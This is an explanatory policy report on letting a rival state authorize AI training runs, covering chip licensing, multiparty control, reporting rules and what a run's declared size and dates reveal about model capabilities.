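# What a state would reveal by letting a rival authorize its AI training runs

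## What would it mean for a rival state to authorize a training run?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. Training the largest models occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Some proposals for restraining frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) would let a foreign rival approve or block such runs before they start. In this report, the host state is the state whose runs need permission, and the authorizer is the rival that grants or refuses it. The United States could authorize Chinese runs, China could authorize American ones, or each could hold a veto over the other. No two states have such an arrangement today. If they did, neither side could race ahead unnoticed, but each request would also reveal to a competitor how large the run is, when and where it happens, and perhaps what the chips are computing.

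### Training runs and the chips behind them

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers called weights. Computers train a network by repeatedly passing data through it and adjusting the weights slightly at each step, until the network does its task well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

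These operations take place on AI chips, specialized processors that descend from graphics cards. Developers install them by the thousand in data centers and link them so tightly that they work as a single machine, a cluster. No chip runs at its peak speed all the time, and the share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilization. So:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

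A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 96 days on 30,000 chips, if each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent utilization. On 100,000 such chips, it takes about 29 days.

Proposals for outside control concentrate on chips because data, algorithms and finished models are so easy to copy that they are hard to control. Chips are physical objects, and a large cluster needs a building and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues add that compute is easy to measure and that very few companies can make the hardware. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

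### Shared control over the start switch

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) listed shared control over whether an AI system runs as a problem for researchers. Sastry and colleagues later applied this idea to training runs and called it multiparty control. Several parties, or a third party that governs on their behalf, would share a metaphorical "start switch", and each could vote on a large training run or veto it.

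The technical part uses digital signatures, which are short pieces of data that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Under a multisignature protocol, a message is valid only when every required party has signed it. Sastry and colleagues suggest modifying the hardware and software of AI chips so that the chips begin processing a workload only once all parties have signed it. This requirement could cover inference (running a finished model) as well as training.

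Sastry and colleagues take their precedent from nuclear weapons. Permissive action links are locks that keep a weapon unusable until more than one authorized person has helped unlock it, which guards against error and against a lone actor with bad intentions. The precedent is reasonable as engineering but much weaker politically, because the people who unlock a weapon normally serve one government and have no reason to hide the weapon's purpose from each other. The configurations that Sastry and colleagues spell out give the control rights to regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Giving one of the signatures to a rival state extends their proposal to the case where the signers trust each other least.

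Sastry and colleagues see both benefits and risks in multiparty control. It spreads power, since no single actor can impose a dangerous project on everyone else, but it also gives each veto holder enormous power. They cite cases in which well-meant veto rights blocked desirable projects, including some that served the goals behind the vetoes. They describe technical enforcement methods in general as highly speculative, with unproven feasibility and robustness, and think multiparty control may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

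### How a digital license works

Shared control needs a chip that stays idle, or nearly so, until permission arrives. The closest designs are called offline licensing, because the chip can check a permission without a live connection to whoever issued it. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, proposed licensing as a tool of AI governance in 2024. That same year, James Petrie worked out a version in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. O'Gara and colleagues draw on both. The scheme combines a license, a meter that counts use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out.

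A cycle begins when the operator of a data center requests permission for a certain amount of computing. The technical designs don't specify what else the request would have to contain. The authorizer then reviews the request. O'Gara and colleagues treat who should issue licenses, and how, as mainly a policy question, though they see a use for systems in which several parties issue them jointly.

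To authorize the run, the license provider writes a small file and signs it with a private key. The file states how much work the chip may do and includes ID numbers for the license and the chip. The chip stores the provider's public key in memory that the chip's owner cannot alter, and uses it to check the signature before running at full capacity. Secure Boot already does something similar on personal computers: it prevents a computer from starting if its firmware lacks an authentic signature. Intel also sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

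As the chip runs, the meter could count arithmetic operations, energy use, traffic to memory or traffic between chips. Petrie prefers clock cycles, the timing signals that pace a processor, because they are relatively easy to track, hard to tamper with and a good proxy for the operations used in training. Once the chip uses up its allowance, it shuts down or slows down, and the operator has to apply for a new license.

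The size of the allowance affects both how much control the authorizer has and how much it learns. If each license covers one week of work, the 96-day run above would need 14 successive licenses per chip, or 420,000 across the 30,000 chips. The authorizer could change its mind every week, and would also hear from the host state every week. With a single allowance for the whole run, it would hear from the host only once and could not stop the run after signing. The license needs only a counter inside the chip. It does not require a metering record, which is a log of how much, when and in what way the chips were used. The states would have to decide whether that log ever leaves the building.

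Petrie's design prevents the obvious forms of cheating. An operator cannot forge a license without the private key. The chip rejects a license number lower than the last one it accepted, so old licenses cannot be reused, and the chip's own number prevents one license from being used on many machines. Physical attacks are more worrying. O'Gara and colleagues mention tampering with the meter, bypassing the throttle and interfering with the mechanism while the power is off. Between rival states, the likely attacker owns the chips, keeps them in its own buildings and has a state's resources. Nobody has shown that a licensing mechanism would withstand an attacker in that position.

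Putting an American key in chips bound for China would be easier than putting a Chinese key in the chips that American developers use. The leading firms in the supply chain are Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment, and O'Gara and colleagues observe that such companies are mostly in countries allied with the United States. For China to authorize American runs, firms outside its control would have to build its key into their chips. A mutual veto would need both keys in both countries' chips, including those that China designs for itself. Each side would also have to accept a rival's switch in its computing infrastructure, and Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious actors could turn a remote shutdown mechanism against its owners.

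### Permission before a run, verification after it

Permission is easy to confuse with verification, in which a developer trains without prior approval and later shows that it kept to the rules. Chips might store protected logs of their workloads for an inspector to check afterwards, or supply attestations, which are signed statements from the hardware about what it is or what it has run. O'Gara and colleagues describe reports of this kind on the amount of compute, the data and the training techniques. Verification can deter violations and expose them after the run, whereas a license can prevent the run from starting.

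A request for permission tells the authorizer about a training run before the model exists. The authorizer also learns of runs that the host state later cancels or that the authorizer itself refuses. A report after the fact protects secrecy better in this respect, because it covers only past runs and the parties can agree to delay it until the information has lost some of its value.

The two designs for permission also differ in what the authorizer signs. In the scheme of Sastry and colleagues, the parties sign a particular workload. In offline licensing, the provider signs a quantity of work, and the meter counts a million clock cycles the same way whether they train a military model or answer customers' questions. Quantity licenses therefore reveal less and give the authorizer less control. An authorizer that cares what a run is for would have to learn something about the program before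 signing or verify it later, so a workable arrangement would probably combine permission with verification.

Shared authorization also creates what Sastry and colleagues treat as a separate problem of information security. To decide sensibly, holders of votes and vetoes "must be informed of the relevant features of the training run", and some of those details are sensitive. An authorizer that knew nothing about the runs could only approve them all or refuse them all. Sastry and colleagues' discussion of sensitive details mainly concerns individuals and companies, but they also list the leakage of strategic information among the general risks of governing compute. When the authorizer is a rival state, strategic information becomes the main concern. They recommend scoping very carefully what veto-holders see, and suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement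 is true without revealing anything else.

Rival states already watch each other's data centers, read each other's publications and spy on each other. How much the arrangement harms the host state therefore depends on the added exposure, meaning what the authorizer learns that it would not otherwise know.

### Where the two governments stand in late 2026

In July 2026 people at AI developers called for tools to pace AI development, and a chip that waits for permission would be one such tool. The United States and China have since begun talks on AI with a much more modest agenda. On September 20 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Chip export controls were not part of the talks, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later China's commerce ministry announced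 that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

President Xi's visit to Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. The two governments instead published parallel statements within about a day of each other, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The statements establish a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term). The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. China's foreign ministry said on September 28 that it was willing to continue the dialogue, but that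 the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Bessent described the agenda more fully on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

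The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue.

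None of these commitments gives either state authority over the other's training runs. The incident channel is for reporting things that have already gone wrong, and the states can exchange testing methods without describing a particular run. The closest existing equivalent to permission is the American export license for chips, a legal document unrelated to the digital licenses described above. It works in only one direction and covers the sale of hardware, regardless of what the buyer later computes with it. In November, according to AsiaOne, Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with such a license, Chinese customers were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry, and the US Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, including those for data centers abroad where Chinese entities rent computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet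 again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

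## What would a request for permission have to disclose?

The designs for digital licenses don't specify what a request must contain, because that depends on what the authorizer has to decide. For example, the authorizer needs to know a training run's size to enforce a limit on size, but only its location to enforce a limit on where runs take place. The table compares four rules that two rival states might agree on. Nobody appears to have drafted a request form for any of them, so the right-hand column is an estimate based on the reporting rules that governments have written for companies and on what researchers think inspectors would want.

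| Rule | Least information a decision needs | What an authorizer would probably ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Confirmation that the run, plus any earlier training it builds on, stays under the cap | Planned FLOP, number and type of chips, utilization, start and end dates, the model the run starts from |
| Limit on where runs happen | Confirmation that every chip in the run is in an approved place | Addresses, chip serial numbers, links between sites, inspections or cameras |
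| Required safety test | A pass or fail on an agreed test, tied to one particular model | Scores, full test results, safeguards, access to the model |
| Open judgment about danger | No fixed minimum | All of the above, plus purpose, training data, methods, security measures and plans for use |

### What each rule requires

To enforce a compute cap, the authorizer needs to know little more than whether a run stays under the cap, but the host state also has to declare whether the run continues an earlier model. Otherwise, a developer could reach 10^27 FLOP in ten runs of 10^26, each starting from the previous run's weights, without ever exceeding a cap of 10^26. Over a few years, these declarations would show the authorizer which projects the host state keeps building on.

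The authorizer would also want the underlying figures, so that it could check them against each other. If the host state declares 30,000 chips for 96 days but only half of 10^26 FLOP, it has to explain why the chips ran at 20 percent utilization instead of 40. The same figures also show roughly how capable the model will be.

Checking a cap also requires information about more than the run itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data center could keep a registry of its chips' activities to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The authorizer would then learn something about all the other work in the data center, including work that needs no permission. Developers may also learn to spread one large run over many sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor fairly small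 data centers. They give 5,000 chips as an example of how much compute could contribute to such a run.

A rule about where runs take place would require less disclosure. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart note that this might reveal only a general location, which would be enough if the rule is that runs must stay inside the host state's borders. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key and answers from somewhere else. An authorizer worried about this will want inspectors to count the chips and install cameras. Inspections need no new technology, but the host state would have to give inspectors the building's address and let them see inside.

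A safety test is hard to require before a run starts, because the model doesn't exist yet. The authorizer could instead base permission on how the developer's previous model performed, or license the run in stages and require a test before each new stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) includes tests at regular intervals of training compute among its examples of possible rules. Even if the authorizer learned only whether the model passed each test, it could tell how quickly the run was progressing.

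Full results would reveal much more. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by how safely the British and American AI safety institutes could share it with similar institutes in other countries. It treats evaluation standards as safe to share by default, but puts test results from an unreleased model in the most restricted group, along with weights, proprietary datasets and pre-release access to the model. Thurnherr worries that results could leak to competitors and point them toward research directions they hadn't considered promising. States have far more reason to hesitate before giving such results to a rival than to a network of partners.

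The tests that matter most for safety also tend to measure abilities with military uses. The 2023 US executive order on AI listed tests on helping people acquire biological weapons and on discovering software vulnerabilities. A domestic regulator would treat a high score on the vulnerability test as a warning, while a rival would use it to estimate the host state's ability to attack the rival's computers. Reporting only that a model failed a safety test, without the score, would still reveal some of this information if the rival knew what the test measured.

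If the authorizer may refuse any run it considers dangerous, nothing limits what a request might have to disclose. Any fact could matter to that judgment, so the host state can hardly object that a question is irrelevant. The authorizer loses nothing by asking, while a host state that declines to answer risks a refusal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats discretionary enforcement as a possible supplement to agreements based on fixed rules. Using discretion this way would help the host state keep its secrets, because routine requests could be approved under the fixed rules and the authorizer would need to ask broader questions only about exceptions.

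The argument for discretion is that fixed rules can miss dangerous systems. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on FLOP or on a benchmark score may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, a specialized system that surpassed humans at predicting protein structures with fewer than 10^23 operations. A cap set for general-purpose models would not cover a dangerous system trained with that little compute. So the states have to choose between a crude rule that requires little disclosure and a more precise one that requires a great deal. Between rivals, the crude rule looks like the better starting point, especially if they renegotiate it often. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review thresholds at least once a year.

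### Reporting rules that could serve as models

Governments have already asked developers for much of this information. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to collect it from American companies. The department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed replacing the survey with regular reports, Federal Register (2024). A separate proposal covered foreigners who train models on American cloud services. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) summarizes the proposal's reporting duty. The European Union's 2024 AI Act also imposes duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models.

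| Rule | Who reports | Fields | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | US developers of models above 10^26 operations (10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data); owners of clusters with a peak of 10^20 operations a second | Current and planned training; ownership of weights; physical and cyber protections; safety test results; location and total computing power of clusters | "On an ongoing basis" | Revoked in January 2025 |
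| Commerce proposal for regular reports | US developers planning runs above 10^26 operations; buyers and builders of large clusters | Planned runs and clusters, then answers to questions on the order's topics | Quarterly, looking six months ahead; 30 days to answer questions | Apparently never finalized |
| Commerce proposal for cloud services | US cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models with possible uses in cyberattacks | At least the customer's identity and the existence of the run | 15 calendar days | Apparently never finalized |
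| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Notice that the model meets the threshold; documentation of design, data, compute, training time, energy use and tests | Two weeks for the notice; documentation on request | In force |

AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. Its evidence on the two proposals is older. The entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* lists the proposed requirement for regular reports as unfinished, based on a copy from November 2024. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the cloud rule as unfinished, based on a copy from March 2025.

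None of these deadlines would suit a permission system. A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second is the same size as the 100,000-chip example above, and would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If a developer decided on April 16 to start such a run immediately, its next report under the Commerce proposal would be due on July 15, two months after the run ended. A cloud company's report could arrive when the run was half finished. The Commerce proposal also allows 30 days for answers, 14 for correcting an incomplete reply and 7 for clarifications, so one round of each could take 51 days, plus the time officials need to read the replies.

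An authorizer therefore has to learn about runs while they are still being planned. The six-month preview in the Commerce proposal comes closest to this. It would give a rival a forecast of the host state's AI program, updated four times a year.

If the threshold for needing permission depended on the type of model, a request could also reveal the type. The executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because much smaller models of this kind might help design weapons. If permission worked the same way, a request for a run of 10^24 FLOP would reveal that the host state was training a biological model, because no other run of that size would need permission. A rival could also learn from a lack of requests. Under the Commerce proposal, a company that had once reported a large run or cluster would have to confirm for the next seven quarters that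 it had nothing new to report. A quarter without requests would give a rival much the same information, provided it trusted the host state not to train in secret.

The quarterly notice would have been short. Most of the disclosure would have come afterwards, when the department sent questions that "must address, but may not be limited to" the topics in the executive order. One topic is any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. A government can reasonably ask its own companies such open-ended questions because they can complain to courts and legislators. A rival that copied the wording would in effect have the fourth rule in the table above.

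The EU requires the most detail about the model itself. Annex XI of the AI Act covers the model's architecture and number of weights, the training methods and the reasons for key design choices, where the data came from, the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed. Developers must keep this documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The duties have applied since August 2025, and they cover American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe. A foreign authority can already demand a detailed account of another country's training runs. But developers can avoid these duties by leaving the European market, and they couldn't avoid a rival authorizer that way. The rival would also be building competing models, which the AI Office isn't.

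In the United States, attention has since moved from training runs to finished models. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for classified tests of advanced models' cyber capabilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*. An authorizer that waited until a model was finished could still block its release, but it would be too late to prevent its training.

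### Declaring chips and declaring their use

Executive Order 14110 had separate provisions for what companies train and for the clusters they own. Baker and colleagues divide disclosures similarly in their framework for checking compliance with international agreements. Organizations would declare which large AI clusters they own, perhaps down to individual chips, and separately declare what they use the clusters for. Declarations of use would include model weights, training data, data from the model's users, training code and technical details such as utilization.

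Baker and colleagues consider declarations of use more sensitive because they contain the core intellectual property of AI companies. Whoever obtains the weights and algorithms gains an immediate economic benefit and perhaps, eventually, a strategic one. A list of data centers is less directly useful to a competitor. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use it to choose military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger. They suggest that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the risk.

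This ranking is convincing for the declarations Baker and colleagues have in mind, which contain the model itself. They want computers to check these declarations confidentially and release only a small result, never the contents. A request that states a run's size and dates is also information about use, but it reveals far less than a file of weights. A full list of sites and chips could well be more sensitive than such a request. Buildings stay where they are for years, and Sastry and colleagues observe that cloud companies often release little about the location and capacity of their large data centers.

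Even if its requests are short, the host state would probably have to declare ownership of its AI hardware. A cap on declared runs means little if other clusters remain hidden, so Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check for undeclared large clusters and for large undeclared uses of known ones. Aarne and Petrie likewise propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. So even when a one-word answer satisfies a compute cap, verifying it requires an inventory of that hardware. The inventory is sensitive because American officials could use an accurate count of Chinese chips to judge how well their export controls work, and Chinese planners could use a count of American chips to see how much capacity they have to match.

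### When the regulator is the rival

Sastry and colleagues warn that information can reach geopolitical rivals even when companies give it only to their own government. A regulator that collects reports from every large developer would have an unusually complete view of frontier AI, and its files would attract spies from companies and states. Officials could also take what they know to a competing firm or another country. Leading developers increasingly keep secret how much compute they use to train their best models, and sometimes only a select group of employees knows the details that regulators want. A rival could tell from the compute figure alone how much it would need to invest to match an existing model. Mandatory reporting could therefore intensify the competition that regulators hoped to restrain.

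The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" in its Federal Register notice and asked the public how it should collect and store the data.

A rival that authorizes a state's training runs openly receives information its spies would otherwise have to steal. Besides narrow requests, Sastry and colleagues recommend secure channels and limits on who can see the information. These two measures would still help against third countries, which would have good reason to break into the authorizer's files, but they don't protect the host state from the authorizer. For that, the host state has to disclose less in the first place or use methods that prove a run is permitted without describing it.

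Developers would also lose legal protection for what they disclose. The Commerce Department promised to treat reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bars officials from disclosing them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. Neither American nor Chinese courts could enforce such a promise against the other country's officials. A treaty could forbid the authorizer from passing information to its own AI companies, but the host state would struggle to prove a violation, because a developer that notices its competitors making better decisions can't easily tell whether they read its file.

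Some information that reassures a domestic regulator would be dangerous to give a rival. Under the executive order, companies had to describe the physical and digital protections around their training runs and weights, and to state who possessed the weights. A government needs to know this to prevent theft, but a rival's intelligence service would learn from the same answers where to look and what defenses to expect. The authorizer has a legitimate interest in these protections, since terrorists who stole a dangerous model could harm both countries. But an independent inspector could confirm that the protections meet an agreed standard, so the authorizer would not need to see a description of them.

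Developers might also become less open with their own governments. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from a safety institute that shares it too widely, at least where no law compels them to provide it. They would have a much stronger reason to withhold information that would be passed to a rival state, and a government that knows less about its own developers is less able to vouch for them.

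A state that requests permission has a record of what it told its rival, whereas after a theft it may never find out what the rival learned. It can use that record to decide what to protect more carefully in the future. It can also weigh the harm of answering a question against the value of the run, and withdraw the request if the harm is too great. That harm depends largely on what an expert could infer from the most basic entries on the form, the size of the run and its dates.

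## How much could a rival infer about a model's abilities from a run's size and dates?

If a host state declares the number and type of chips a run will use and how long it will last, the authorizer can calculate the training compute to within about a factor of two. Predicting the finished model's abilities from its training compute is much harder. Figures that AI developers published in late 2026 suggest that outsiders have often misestimated even the compute.

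### From a request to a number of operations

Suppose the host state plans to train for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, the formula for training compute gives:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

An authorizer that knows only that utilization lies between 25 and 50 percent can estimate the run's total compute at 1.9 to 3.9 × 10^26 operations. *Estimation*, a guide to how the research organization Epoch AI fills in its public database of AI models, puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50 percent, so a rival could narrow the range a little using public information. Metering that reveals utilization would remove most of the remaining uncertainty.

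Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Older chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips process them about 4.4 times as fast, according to Vladimir Nesov, who estimates AI model sizes from public information, in a comment on the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A request that names the chip but not the number format therefore adds a factor of two to four to the uncertainty. The states would also have to agree on whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, since Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for number format.

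Each extra entry on the form lets the authorizer calculate something else. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter (another name for a weight) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

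If the host state in the example also disclosed that it would train on 3 × 10^13 tokens, the authorizer could divide 3.1 × 10^26 by 6 × 3 × 10^13 and get about 1.7 × 10^12 parameters. Because the authorizer doesn't know the utilization, the estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^12 to 2.2 × 10^12.

The calculation assumes that all the compute went into this kind of training and that the token count includes repeats. If a quarter of the compute went into other stages of training, the answer drops to about 1.3 × 10^12. Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only some of their parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, the formula gives the number of active parameters, and the whole model may be several times larger.

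The number of active parameters matters to a rival because it largely determines how much computation the model needs to run. At two operations per parameter, the model in the example needs about 3.5 × 10^12 operations for each token it reads or writes. If the host state ran the finished model on the training cluster at the same utilization, the cluster could process about 12 million tokens a second. A military planner could then roughly estimate how many copies of the model could write software or search for vulnerabilities at once.

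### From compute to ability

Researchers have trained many similar models of different sizes and found that performance improves fairly predictably with compute. These patterns, called scaling laws, usually describe how well a model predicts text, which is only indirectly related to what it can do.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked compute to a broader measure of ability. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and fitted both to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different scale. Although the fit used no information about compute, ability turned out to rise roughly in a straight line with its logarithm:

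ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods used to train it. Ho and colleagues estimated k at about 0.17 from three families of Meta models. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 0.12 to a model's ability, a fifth of the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). So a host state protects little by keeping utilization secret, because being uncertain about compute by a factor of two only slightly affects a rival's forecast of ability.

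The quality of training methods changes quickly, and the authorizer cannot see it on the form. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold each year. At that rate, a rival that misjudges the host state's methods by just under five months (ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 years) makes as large a mistake as one that misjudges the compute by a factor of two.

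The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. If the true rate is fiftyfold, doubling the compute is worth only about two months of improvement in methods. Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may not be true.

### The case for watching compute

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes treating advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium because, in their view, compute largely determines what AI can do. Some of the best statistical support for that view comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson. They compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and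 reasoning. Among the best models, differences in training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. For a given developer and release period, a model that scores 50 percent would be expected to score about 56 percent with twice the compute and about 69 percent with ten times as much.

If this still holds, an authorizer could rank the host state's largest projects fairly well by size alone. But the finding rests on one benchmark and on data that end in early 2025. The best model in the final period was GPT-4.5, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. On the broader scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores below o1 (2.28), which OpenAI released earlier.

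Compute predicts performance much less well away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32 percent of the variation in performance. Mertens and colleagues also found that, among models from the same company and after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. At a sixfold improvement a year, that gap equals about two years of algorithmic progress. The flagship models that most interest a rival probably vary less, because the comparison includes many small and specialized models.

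### Why two runs of the same size can produce very different models

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and developers measure its errors with a number called loss. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good results on tasks such as solving science problems or writing code. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage.

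Jared Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. His article compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
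| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company. Between GPT-4o and o3, ability rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer.

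An authorizer might never see this later training, since a developer could split it into runs too small to need permission. A rule based on the total training behind a model would cover those runs, but the developer would then have to report each stage, and the rival could see how the developer divides its effort between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

A model's ability also depends partly on how much computation it uses after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and generally do better when they can work longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability and attributed the speedup to these models. A rival would not learn from authorizing a training run how long the host state will let the finished model work on a problem.

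Training data can mislead a rival too. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model inherits some of the larger one's ability, although its training run uses relatively little compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. The rival could correct for distillation only if the host state declared where the training data came from.

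Since early 2026, the relationship between pretraining and ability seems to have shifted again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found from figures OpenAI published in November that its pretraining loss was falling about seven times faster than in 2022–2025. Improvement on measures of ability did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Any formula a rival had fitted to older models would probably have failed during this period.

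### What Anthropic's disclosure showed about outside estimates

Kaplan also disclosed in the article that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many used far less and that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The totals include reinforcement learning, so leaving out later stages of training does not explain why they are low.

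When Epoch AI lacks details about a model's training, it sometimes estimates the compute from benchmark scores, assuming the model needed about as much as others with similar scores. A developer with unusually good methods will then appear to have used more compute than it did. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, which would help explain why the estimates for its models were too high.

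Epoch AI labels its estimates by reliability. It expects "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 rests on secondhand reports and belongs in the speculative group. A rival's intelligence service may do better, but a declaration of chips and dates accurate to within a factor of two would still be much more precise than what the public knows.

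Nesov's comments show how much an expert can infer from one new fact. He had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations to train its Opus 4 models. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware involved, cut his estimate of active parameters from 650 billion to about 450 billion, and changed his assumptions about the number format, the utilization and the ratio of tokens to parameters. He also warned against reading too much into the word "most", since Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. He made these revisions using only an upper limit on a group of unnamed models, whereas an authorizer would receive a figure for each run.

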